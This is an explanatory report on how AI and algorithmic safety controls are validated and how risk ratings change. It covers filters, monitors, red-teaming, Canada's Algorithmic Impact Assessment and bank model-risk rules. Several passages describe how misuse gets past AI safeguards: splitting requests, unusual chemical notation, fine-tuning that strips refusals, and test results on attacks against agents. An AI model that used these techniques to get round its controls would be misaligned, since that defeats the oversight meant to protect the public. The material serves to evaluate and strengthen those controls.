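# External validation of AI safety controls and the re-rating of residual risk

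## How controls change a risk rating

Developers of AI systems, and organisations that use them, put safety controls around systems that could do harm. A company that sells access to a language model may filter requests for help with weapons, close the accounts of people who keep sending them, or pay staff to read suspicious conversations. It usually claims that the remaining risk is lower than the original risk, and often that it is low enough for release. In external validation, people who work for neither the developer nor the user of the system check whether the controls do what is claimed. This check, or other new evidence, sometimes leads to a re-rating, or reclassification, which moves the risk from one class to another, such as from "high" to "medium" or back.

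Most of the vocabulary is older than AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its terms from ISO 31073, an international standard, and follows the usual practice in safety work of treating risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. Inherent risk is the risk a system poses before accounting for any controls. A control, or safeguard, is a measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place.

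Some residual risk nearly always remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), describes this as the risk that developers cannot fully design out. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A control can also lower one risk while raising another. In the paper's illustration, a developer trains a model on human feedback, finds that it still gives harmful answers to some harmful requests, and adds another kind of training to catch them. The feedback training may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, which the risk owner may choose to accept.

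The risk owner needs to compare the residual risk with the risk tolerance, which is the highest residual risk that a decision-maker has said it will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favours stating the tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, or at least as a yearly probability for a scenario described in words, such as a 10% chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It follows the example of aviation, where the US regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. As of early 2025, no AI developer had stated a tolerance in this form. Companies set one implicitly through the controls they chose, and outsiders had little way to tell what it was.

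### What a validator can ask

Assessing a control involves three separate questions. The first is whether the design is adequate, so that a filter working exactly as specified would close the route to harm. A filter that reads only English is poorly designed if attackers can write in Russian. The second is whether the control is in place for every customer in the product people use. A well-designed filter has no effect on large customers' requests if an engineer has switched it off for them. The third is whether the control works against realistic attempts to get past it. A filter that is well designed and running may still fail when somebody splits a forbidden request into ten innocent-looking ones.

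Outside experts can contribute to the answers in several ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the AI developers that belong to the Forum, sorts their work into three functions:

- **Confirmation** is an examination of the developer's own assessment. Outsiders may re-run its tests, ask whether those tests measure what they are supposed to measure, or read through the whole chain of reasoning from results to conclusion.
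- **Robustness** work applies methods that the developer did not use. It includes adversarial testing (red-teaming), in which skilled people try to break the safeguards.
- **Supplementation** lends the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. A biosecurity specialist might help to design a test for internal use.

Supplementation is hardly validation, since the Forum describes it as "less about evaluating claims" than about building a tailored assessment or adding capacity. When a developer says that outside experts took part in its safety work, those experts may not have checked its conclusions.

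The other two functions cover different parts of the problem. Reviewers who work from documents can judge a control's design. The Forum notes that they learn what the designers intended but little about how the system performs under stress. Adversarial testers get direct evidence on whether a control holds, though the result depends heavily on their skill and inventiveness. The Forum's list seems to give the least coverage to whether the control is in place. Attacks on the live product answer part of that question, but nothing in the list resembles an inspection of the running system across all its customers.

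### A worked example

An invented case shows how much the risk rating can depend on the answers. Suppose people make 20 serious attempts a year to misuse an AI system, and 10% of them would succeed if there were no controls. The inherent risk is 20 × 0.10 = 2 harms a year, on average. The developer adds a filter that stops 90% of attempts and a monitor that stops 80% by checking the system's outputs. Suppose also that the boundary between "low" and "medium" risk is 0.1 harms a year, or one harm a decade.

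The filter lets through a tenth of the attempts. If the monitor fails independently of the filter, it lets through a fifth of that tenth, which leaves 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 harms a year. But the two controls may share a weakness. In the extreme case, every attempt that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, so the monitor adds nothing and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 harms a year remain.

| Assumption | Share of attempts that pass all controls | Harms a year | Class |
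|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100% | 2 | Medium |
| Filter and monitor fail independently | 2% | 0.04 | Low |
| Everything that passes the filter also passes the monitor | 10% | 0.2 | Medium |

Both rows with controls use the same two test results, 90% and 80%. The risk rating depends on which row is right, and an evaluator who tests the filter and the monitor separately, however carefully, cannot determine that.

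Whether the rating changes depends on *q*, the share of attempts passing the filter that also pass the monitor. The residual risk is 0.2 × *q*, which falls below the boundary only if *q* is less than one half. The value of *q* is 0.2 if the controls fail independently, 1 if their failures overlap completely, and 0 if the monitor catches everything the filter misses. A validator can measure *q* by attacking the two controls together and counting the attempts that pass both. This takes more attempts than one might expect, because only about ten of 100 random attempts will reach the monitor. With ten attempts, even if the monitor's true pass rate were one half, a tester would see two or fewer get past it about one time in eighteen.

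Controls can share weaknesses. For example, the Forum mentions the trick of writing a chemical compound in an unusual notation. If the filter and the monitor both look for the usual names, perhaps because the same team built them from the same list, the trick gets past both. This is called correlated failure, and it is why the Forum wants reviewers to ask whether layers of defence prevent single points of failure. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of its controls has assumed that they fail independently, and a validator should ask for evidence that they do.

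The same calculation can also show how well the controls must perform. Campos and colleagues describe a relation between a threshold on how dangerous the system is, a threshold on how well the controls perform, and the tolerance, in which any two determine the third. With an inherent risk of 2 harms a year and a tolerance of 0.1, the controls together must stop at least 95% of attempts. If the developer cannot reach that figure, Campos and colleagues recommend pausing development until it can.

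### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a validator makes 30 random attempts against the filter and the monitor together, and none gets through. Thirty attempts are too few to show that the failure rate is close to zero.

If a pair of controls has a true failure rate of 10%, its chance of getting through 30 independent trials without a failure is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Statisticians usually report the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time, which is 9.5% for 30 trials. By an approximation called the rule of three, this upper limit (at 95% confidence) is about 3 divided by *n* after *n* trials with no failures. The limit is therefore roughly 10% after 30 clean trials, 5% after 60, and 1% after 300.

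In the example, a 10% failure rate for the two controls together means 0.2 harms a year, the same as with complete overlap. So 30 trials without a failure do not rule out a medium rating. The validator would need about 60 such trials to support a "low" rating, and about 150 to support the developer's figure of 0.04 harms a year.

Even 150 trials would be enough only if they resembled real attempts, and with misuse they rarely do. The rule of three assumes that the tester draws attempts at random from the same population that the control will face, but an attacker changes his method when it fails. If 2% of random attempts pass both controls, as in the independent case, and a would-be attacker makes 50 different, independent tries, the chance that at least one works is about 64%. If the 20 yearly attempts are treated as 20 such attackers, the residual risk is about 1.3 harms a year, most of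 the way back to the inherent risk of 2. An attacker who finds a method that works can also repeat or publish it, after which the old failure rate has little meaning.

People who could carry out a harmful plan are probably also better at getting past a filter. If so, the controls stop the dangerous tenth of attempts less often than the rest, whereas the example assumed the same rate for both. The average over all attempts would then overstate how well the controls stop the dangerous ones.

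Adversarial testing is meant to address this, since the testers search for weak points as an attacker would. But the Forum concedes that expert teams may miss new methods, and that the most dangerous ones may be discovered only after release, when many different people start probing the system. A failed attack by good testers with plenty of time is better evidence than a failed random trial, but neither gives a failure rate that one can simply multiply by the number of attempts.

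A careful rater leaves a safety margin between the estimated risk and the limit. Ziosi and colleagues say this margin has to allow for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and controls that somebody circumvents or switches off. They find that AI companies often omit it.

### Rating a capability and rating the risk that remains

The calculation above rates residual risk, but many of the ratings that AI companies publish describe what the model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards; OpenAI's thresholds for cyber ability are an example. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the leading companies currently use such thresholds to decide which risks are acceptable. Some stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds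 and require a particular set of safeguards at each one.

Controls on access or output can lower the chance that somebody uses a model's capabilities to cause harm, but they cannot lower its capability rating. A model that can break into a company's network still has that ability after the developer filters its output, limits access to known customers and assigns staff to monitor the logs. The companies' procedures, as the Forum describes them, reflect this distinction in two stages. Developers first assess whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, assess how well these work, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. A model can therefore stay in the highest capability class indefinitely while its residual risk rises and falls.

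When controls reduce a residual-risk rating, the model itself may be unchanged. A capability rating falls only if the model has changed or someone has corrected an earlier measurement.

A few controls act on the capability itself, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count this among the most durable defences because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never had. It is still incomplete, since a user can supply the missing information with the request. Attempts to remove knowledge after training have worked less well. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers restored the knowledge by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples.

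Tse and colleagues mainly discuss open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. For these models, the capability rating and the residual risk rating are nearly the same, because the developer can no longer filter requests or shut accounts, and training on a small number of harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore want assessors to rate the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of the model after modifying it. They also point out that the same model can carry a different risk in a different setting, so the residual risk can change while the capability rating stays the same.

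### Classes, and movement between them

Re-rating a risk means moving it from one class to another, but there is no common set of classes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers' safety frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, and in how often they test.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, describes a scale with three zones. A model in the green zone poses manageable risk and is fit for routine use with continuous monitoring. The yellow zone calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and the red zone for suspending development, deployment or both until the risk has come down. The zones are separated by "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which are thresholds that the laboratory regards as intolerable. To place the lines,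 its researchers consider what a model can do, the setting in which it runs and who might cause harm with it.

In 2025 the researchers tested 18 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and put none in the red zone. For cyberattacks, every model stayed below the yellow line. For persuasion and manipulation, most were in the yellow zone. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, an uncertainty that a three-colour scale cannot show well.

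The laboratory's next full set of results, the updated February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models and also tests controls, with scores before and after. It does not re-rate any model after mitigation. The summary table in the 2025 edition had a column of zones, but the 2026 summary has none, and the conclusions do not move any model from yellow to green.

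A control lowers a risk rating only if it acts on the risk that the rating describes. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen models to resist manipulation, and the average shift in the models' opinions under pressure fell by about 60% in one and about half in the other. But the laboratory had put models in the yellow zone in 2025 largely for their power to influence people, and making a model harder to persuade may not reduce that power. Despite the large effect, it would have been hard to justify a lower persuasion rating on this evidence.

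Other results from the same tests show that a control can have no effect or coincide with more failures. The researchers gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) a written reminder to treat downloaded code and self-made tools as possibly unsafe. When the malicious code came from outside, the reminder cut the rate of successful attacks on Google's Gemini-3-Pro from 95% to under 3%, but the rate for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B stayed at 89%. In a test of whether agents would reuse unsafe tools they had built, the failure rate for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 rose from 40% to 52%. Every percentage in that test is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 cases per model. The rise may therefore represent only three more failures and could be due to chance. The differences between models are less likely to be due to chance. A validator who had tested the reminder only on Gemini-3-Pro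 would have approved a control that did nothing for Seed-OSS.

Ratings can also rise when the controls work exactly as before. In the invented example with independent failures, the residual risk was 0.04 harms a year, well within the low class. It rises above 0.1, and out of that class, if the number of serious attempts grows from 20 a year to more than 50. It reaches 0.12 if an update makes the model more useful to attackers, so that 30% of attempts would succeed without controls instead of 10%. The rating may also have to rise suddenly if someone finds a flaw in the filter or the monitor, or shows that the two share a weakness. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk evaluation as a loop in which developers reassess the risk after each round of controls. If it is still too high, they add more controls, halt the release, or recall a model already on the market.

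Developers can recall a model only while they control it. Tse and colleagues apply the three zones to open-weight releases and explicitly link them to residual risk. A model is green only if the risk stays broadly acceptable for versions that others may make from it, including those without safeguards. Yellow means a restricted or gradual release, for instance to vetted researchers first, and red means the developer suspends the release. If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after its weights are public, the developer cannot take them back, and any further action is largely up to others, such as the platforms that host copies.

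## Canada's scoring rule for government algorithms

Canada's federal government rates the risk of its own automated systems with a numerical score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them, such as who may enter the country or who qualifies for a benefit. Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers add up to a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must provide. Reporting enough controls reduces the score, which may lower the level.

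### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments, maintains a questionnaire called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 edition has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers determine the raw impact score, which can reach 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
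| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The raw score is roughly a measure of inherent risk, although the data questions also cover some measures against bias. It is a weighted sum of answers, with no estimate of how often harm will occur. Severe effects alone therefore cannot put a system in the top levels. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which counts as "moderate impact". Few real systems would score zero for data, but the level still depends heavily on factors other than the harm itself.

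The mitigation score has a maximum of 77 points. Consultations account for 10, and the other 67 are for measures on data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, such as audit trails and a way for people to challenge a decision.

The current score determines the level. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score. At 80% or above, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The maximum is 77 points, and 80% of that is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62 points to get the deduction. It could in principle reach that total without consulting anyone.

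| Level | Meaning | Share of maximum score | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–42 |
| II | Moderate impact | 26–50% | 43–84 |
| III | High impact | 51–75% | 85–126 |
| IV | Very high impact | 76–100% | 127–169 |

The points in the last column assume boundaries at exactly a quarter, a half and three quarters of 169.

The raw impact score is a total of points, and the discount takes off 15% of that total, so the current score is 0.85 times the raw score. The discount could be misread as 15 percentage points because the levels are in percentages.

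A system with a raw score of 93 points, or 55%, is at Level III. The discount removes about 14 points, leaving 79, or 47%, which lowers the system to Level II. For a system with 118 points, or 70%, the discount removes about 18 points, leaving 100, or 59%, which is still Level III. A discount of 15 percentage points would give the same level for each of these systems, but a different level for a system with a raw score of 60%.

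| Raw score | Level before discount | Score after 15% relative discount | Level | Level if 15 percentage points came off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | II | 23.8% | I | I |
| 55% | III | 46.8% | II | II |
| 60% | III | 51.0% | III | II |
| 70% | III | 59.5% | III | III |
| 85% | IV | 72.3% | III | III |

The discount lowers a system by at most one level. It moves a system from Level II to Level I if the raw score is at most about 29%, from Level III to Level II if it is at most about 59%, and from Level IV to Level III if it is at most about 88%. These ranges cover fewer than a fifth of the possible scores in Level II, about a third of those in Level III and just over half of those in Level IV.

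The discount is also all or nothing. With a raw score of 93, a department with 61 mitigation points stays at Level III, and one more point moves it to Level II. Points above 62, up to the maximum of 77, don't increase the discount. A sliding scale would avoid the jump. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which summarizes the government's most recent review, proposed new questions but no change to the discount.

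A department does not lower a system's level by putting in place the safeguards that the directive requires at that level. It can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers fit the system they built. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

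### What a lower level is worth

In its April 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these duties, among others:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A human | A human |
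| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. People affected by a system at the higher levels are also entitled to more information, including the reasons for a refusal.

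The government amended the directive in June 2025. The consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rules on who decides and who approves at Levels III and IV. It added duties at lower levels, so that people would receive notice of every system and an assistant deputy minister would approve those at Levels I and II. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the final amendments strengthened transparency, testing and monitoring, and the accountability of senior officials. The Secretariat's 2026 guidance still lists peer review and human involvement among the duties that increase with the level.

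Under the 2023 rules, the example system whose score fell from 55% to 47% would no longer need a human to make the final decision, or the deputy head's approval. Its department may have earned the reduction mainly with privacy measures and data quality checks, which are useful but do not replace a person who reads a refusal before it goes out. The formula adds all mitigation points together, so a department can use controls on one kind of risk to avoid a safeguard against another.

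### Who checks the answers

Systems at Level II or above need a peer review before launch. When the directive began, the government had no experience running these reviews. The University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government* describes how Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar helped develop the process. The Secretariat drew on their 2020 report for its guidance.

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers may come from:

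- federal, provincial or municipal government
- universities and colleges
- civil society organisations, including labour unions
- outside vendors
- an advisory board that the Secretariat specifies

Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience. The department chooses them, checks them for conflicts of interest and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict. The guide advises departments to choose experts from outside their own staff and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. A civil servant from another department can therefore qualify, despite working for the same government.

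The directive once allowed a department to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. In the 2024 review, officials proposed removing this option because journal referees were unlikely to cover all the technical and ethical questions.

Reviewers must first compare the questionnaire, including the mitigation answers that earned a discount, with the available information and confirm the impact level. Their report must include a statement validating that level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop the review until the department has dealt with them. The guide has no separate check for the discount, even where one mitigation point decides the level.

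Reviewers mainly check documents. The department supplies material such as design documents, source code and bias test results, and reviewers should have access to the model "where possible". They can assess the supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". This kind of review is best suited to judging whether a control's design is adequate. Reviewers can also find evidence that the control is in place, such as a completed privacy assessment. It is harder for them to judge from documents whether the control works under real conditions, and the mitigation score contains no measured failure rate that they could check.

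The reviewers cannot veto a launch. Their report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department then responds in writing, committing to changes or explaining why it rejects a recommendation. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers both documents before the system goes live.

The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. It may choose the summary where security, privacy or intellectual property limits disclosure, and it must justify that choice. The department is encouraged, but not required, to publish its response to the review. While preparing the 2023 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat noted that the directive did not yet require departments to publish information about peer reviews and set no clear deadline for finishing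 them.

The discount itself lets one group of systems avoid this check. A system with a raw score of 43 to 49 points is at Level II and needs a peer review. If its department reports at least 62 mitigation points, the system falls to Level I and needs none. No outside expert then has to verify the mitigation answers, which are the only reason for the lower level.

### An assessment two points below the line

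The published assessment of a machine-learning system for handling the workload of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, shows how narrow the margins can be. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the system a raw impact score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30, which put it at Level I, with no peer review.

The department probably used an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. On that scale, 29 mitigation points are 63% of the maximum, below the 80% needed for a discount. The raw risk score is 24% of its maximum. Level I ended at 31 points, so two more points would have put the system in Level II, which required a peer review.

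The assessment describes human checks. For example, officers go through a recalculation when a client asks about a file, and a separate branch reviews certain contentious issues. These descriptions are public, but at Level I the department did not have to ask an expert whether the checks were adequate.

The same system might get a different score today because the questionnaire has changed. It had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in 2024 and now has 65 and 41. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has examined AI governance tools in several countries, reported that the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress. Frequent revision lets them close gaps but makes scores from different years hard to compare, since a system's level may change because of the new questions alone.

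### Self-reporting and compliance

The department that wants to use a system answers the questions about it. The department has an interest in a low score, since a higher level requires more work and approval from more senior officials. The Secretariat recommends that a team with varied expertise complete the questionnaire, and departments should be ready to supply documentary evidence on request.

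The instructions for missing information make this problem worse. A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a control it cannot confirm. But for risk questions, the rule gives an unknown risk the lowest available score. A department that has not investigated its system's effects could therefore get a lower level than one that has investigated and found problems. In a case as close to the boundary as the Employment Insurance system, one or two such answers could decide whether a peer review takes place.

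The government has responded mainly by making senior officials accountable. Its 2024 proposals would require the responsible assistant deputy minister to approve the questionnaire before publication and sign a summary of how the system meets the directive's requirements. Signing may make officials more careful, but it adds no independent check because the assistant deputy minister runs the programme that will use the system. At Level I, there is no peer review either.

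*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the AI governance and safety group AIGS Canada, recommended continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases for advanced AI, with safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case would require the department to argue from evidence that its controls are sufficient, whereas the questionnaire gives it points for having them. That would be a heavy burden for a simple tool that sorts benefit claims, but more reasonable for a system that recommends whom to investigate or refuse entry.

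It is hard to say how many departments follow the directive. One stated goal of the 2024 review was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that officials thought it incomplete and could not measure it well. They proposed that the Secretariat collect the signed summaries and publish an overview each year. The government needed access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, as well as published assessments, to assemble the first version of a public register of federal AI systems. This does not show how many departments broke the rules, because the register covers AI systems in general and the directive applies only to those used in administrative decisions.

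The 2024 draft would also require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrule the system, and to use these records to correct problems. The records would be better evidence of whether the controls work than anything in the questionnaire. But they could change a system's level only if the department completed a new assessment, and even then frequent failures would raise the score only as far as the questions allowed for them.

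## Independent validation of models in banks

The Canadian government advises its departments to look outside their own staff for reviewers. In banks, a model's reviewers and its builders usually work for the same employer. The reviewers can see the code and the data, and they may have the authority to restrict the model's use. Bank supervisors have spent years trying to make this internal validation independent in practice.

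Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, what their investments are worth and how much capital to hold against losses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and a bulletin on model validation in 2000. The OCC (2011) replaced the bulletin with broader guidance, written jointly with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This guidance is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

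The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) says that models cause losses mainly because they contain errors or because people use sound models for things they were not designed to do. The agencies did not trust developers to judge their own work objectively. They also had doubts about users, who rarely question a result that favours them and may conclude that a model is safe because its decisions have been profitable. A lending team that earns bonuses on volume has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many borrowers, even though the bank bears the losses. The agencies thought validation especially important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

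### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives if they are separate from the developers and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. They need enough technical skill to follow the model and enough knowledge of the business to see how people will use it. They also need authority or senior backing, because otherwise managers can ignore their findings even when they are correct.

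Validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in whether it is found valid. In practice this often means a separate team with its own reporting line, although the agencies judged independence by actions and outcomes. Developers may do some of the testing if an independent party reviews it critically and adds tests of its own. A bank may also hire outside validators, but someone at the bank must be able to understand and evaluate their work. The agencies recognized that outsiders could add knowledge but would raise costs and need time to learn the bank's data and systems. Internal auditors check whether the validators are objective and competent, without repeating the validation.

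The three parts of validation roughly match the three questions about any control: whether its design is adequate, whether it is in place and whether it works.

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design. Validators examine the theory, the assumptions and the data, and test how far the output moves when the inputs change.
- **Ongoing monitoring** includes a check that the running system matches the approved one. Validators verify the data feeds and confirm that only approved people can alter the code, with a log of every change. They also study overrides, where staff reject the model's output. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.
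- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

Outcomes analysis is easier for banks because they have many borrowers, who usually repay or default within a few years. An AI developer trying to prevent rare and catastrophic misuse has no comparable record of outcomes.

Under SR 11-7, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model was supposed to prohibit its use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the bank had resolved them. If the bank could not fix them within the model's framework, it was supposed to reject the model. Risk-control staff were supposed to have the power to restrict a model's use. They could also grant temporary exceptions to the validation procedures, subject to safeguards such as deadlines and limits on use.

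### What US agencies changed in 2026

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the two agencies' 2011 guidance in 2017, and all three replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is less strict.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
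| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
| Use before validation | Possible if data or other limits prevent validation, with compensating controls | Also possible for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Serious findings | Prohibit or tightly constrain use; reject the model if it cannot be fixed | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
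| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new text also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the revision as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

The guidance still covers a credit-scoring system built with conventional machine learning. It may not cover a chatbot that advises borrowers or an agent that processes their applications. If it does not, the bank must choose suitable controls under its own risk policies. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*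 (2026) still described that request as planned.

### Ratings before and after controls

By contrast, *Guideline E-23* from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, extends a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions to all federally regulated financial institutions and explicitly includes AI. OSFI published it in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

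Under E-23, each bank must rate its models by inherent risk. The rating reflects a model's weaknesses, such as complexity or unreliable data, and the damage it could do, given the size of the portfolio and the effect on customers. The bank assesses residual risk separately and may report it to senior managers, but OSFI does not expect it to determine the main oversight of a model. A bank therefore cannot use a control to avoid the review that would test that control. This is nearly the opposite of the Canadian government's rule for its own algorithms, which gives a discount for controls.

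The bank assigns the rating itself, on its own scale. It may start with a provisional rating, which an independent reviewer confirms or challenges. Whoever approves the model then affirms both the rating and the assessment of residual risk. A higher rating requires more frequent and thorough reviews, fuller documentation, more senior approval, closer monitoring and earlier reassessment. A bank may exempt models with negligible inherent risk from most of these requirements, so the decision to call a risk negligible also needs checking.

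The line between inherent risk and controls is not always clear. OSFI considers a model's autonomy in the rating, so a bank could argue for a lower rating because a person makes the final decision, although many would call that person a control. Although the rating is meant to ignore controls, OSFI also warned in the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23* that a model used outside the bank's normal operating environment may deserve a higher rating because the usual controls may no longer work there.

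The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including the generative systems and agents that the US agencies left out. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls and staff capability apply from 7 October 2028.

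The November 2025 draft of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines called for institutions to assess AI risk both before and after controls (Sanganeria, *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, 2026). The assessment covered three factors: impact on customers, operations and compliance; complexity, including how opaque the model was; and reliance, meaning how far critical decisions depended on it (Waystone, *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2026). A higher assessment called for stronger controls throughout the system's life. The final guidelines also let firms tailor their approach to their risks (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management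 guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

### A credit-scoring model from first rating to re-rating

An invented example shows how the steps fit together under E-23. A Canadian bank builds a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within a year. The model will cover a C$2 billion loan portfolio. The bank has three risk ratings, and the model's owner proposes "medium" because a loan officer will check every refusal.

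The reviewer objects that the officer is a control, so the check belongs in the assessment of residual risk. The check would also do little to reduce credit losses, which come from loans that the model wrongly approves. Given the size of the portfolio and the model's complexity, the reviewer recommends a rating of "high", and the bank's model risk committee agrees. The model now needs a more thorough review and more senior approval.

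The reviewer first looks at the design and finds that few borrowers in the training data were self-employed. The reviewer then back-tests the model on 10,000 loans from a later year, comparing predicted with actual defaults.

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Range expected by chance | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 40 | 28–52 | 70 |
| All others | 9,000 | 260 | 229–291 | 240 |
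| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 267–333 | 310 |

The ranges should contain the actual number of defaults about 95% of the time if the predictions are right and borrowers default independently. The total is well within its range, so a validator who looked only at the total would have passed the model. For self-employed borrowers, actual defaults are 75% above the prediction and far outside the range. A recession could also produce such a gap, because many borrowers would then default together, but it would probably affect the other group too. The test includes only people who received loans, so it cannot identify refused applicants who would have repaid.

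The bank could raise every estimate for the self-employed by 75%. This would correct the average without helping the model to tell good borrowers from bad ones. The US agencies accepted such cautious adjustments in 2011, but warned banks not to use them as an excuse to avoid improving a model. The committee instead approves the model for all applicants except the self-employed, whom loan officers assess with an older method. The bank also monitors the model monthly and sets aside capital for unexpected losses. E-23 allows approval despite known weaknesses if safeguards like these are in place.

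A year later, the developers rebuild the model with better data. The reviewer runs the old and new versions on the same loans, finds that the new one predicts defaults accurately in both groups, and recommends lifting the restriction. Later, the bank moves its personal loans to another system and keeps this model only for small overdrafts worth C$40 million in total, and this change in use triggers a new rating.

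| Stage | Inherent rating | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's proposal | Medium | Not yet assessed |
| Reviewer's challenge | High | Not yet assessed |
| Back-test | High | High |
| Restricted use with other controls | High | Medium |
| Rebuilt model | High | Low |
| Overdrafts only | Medium | Low |

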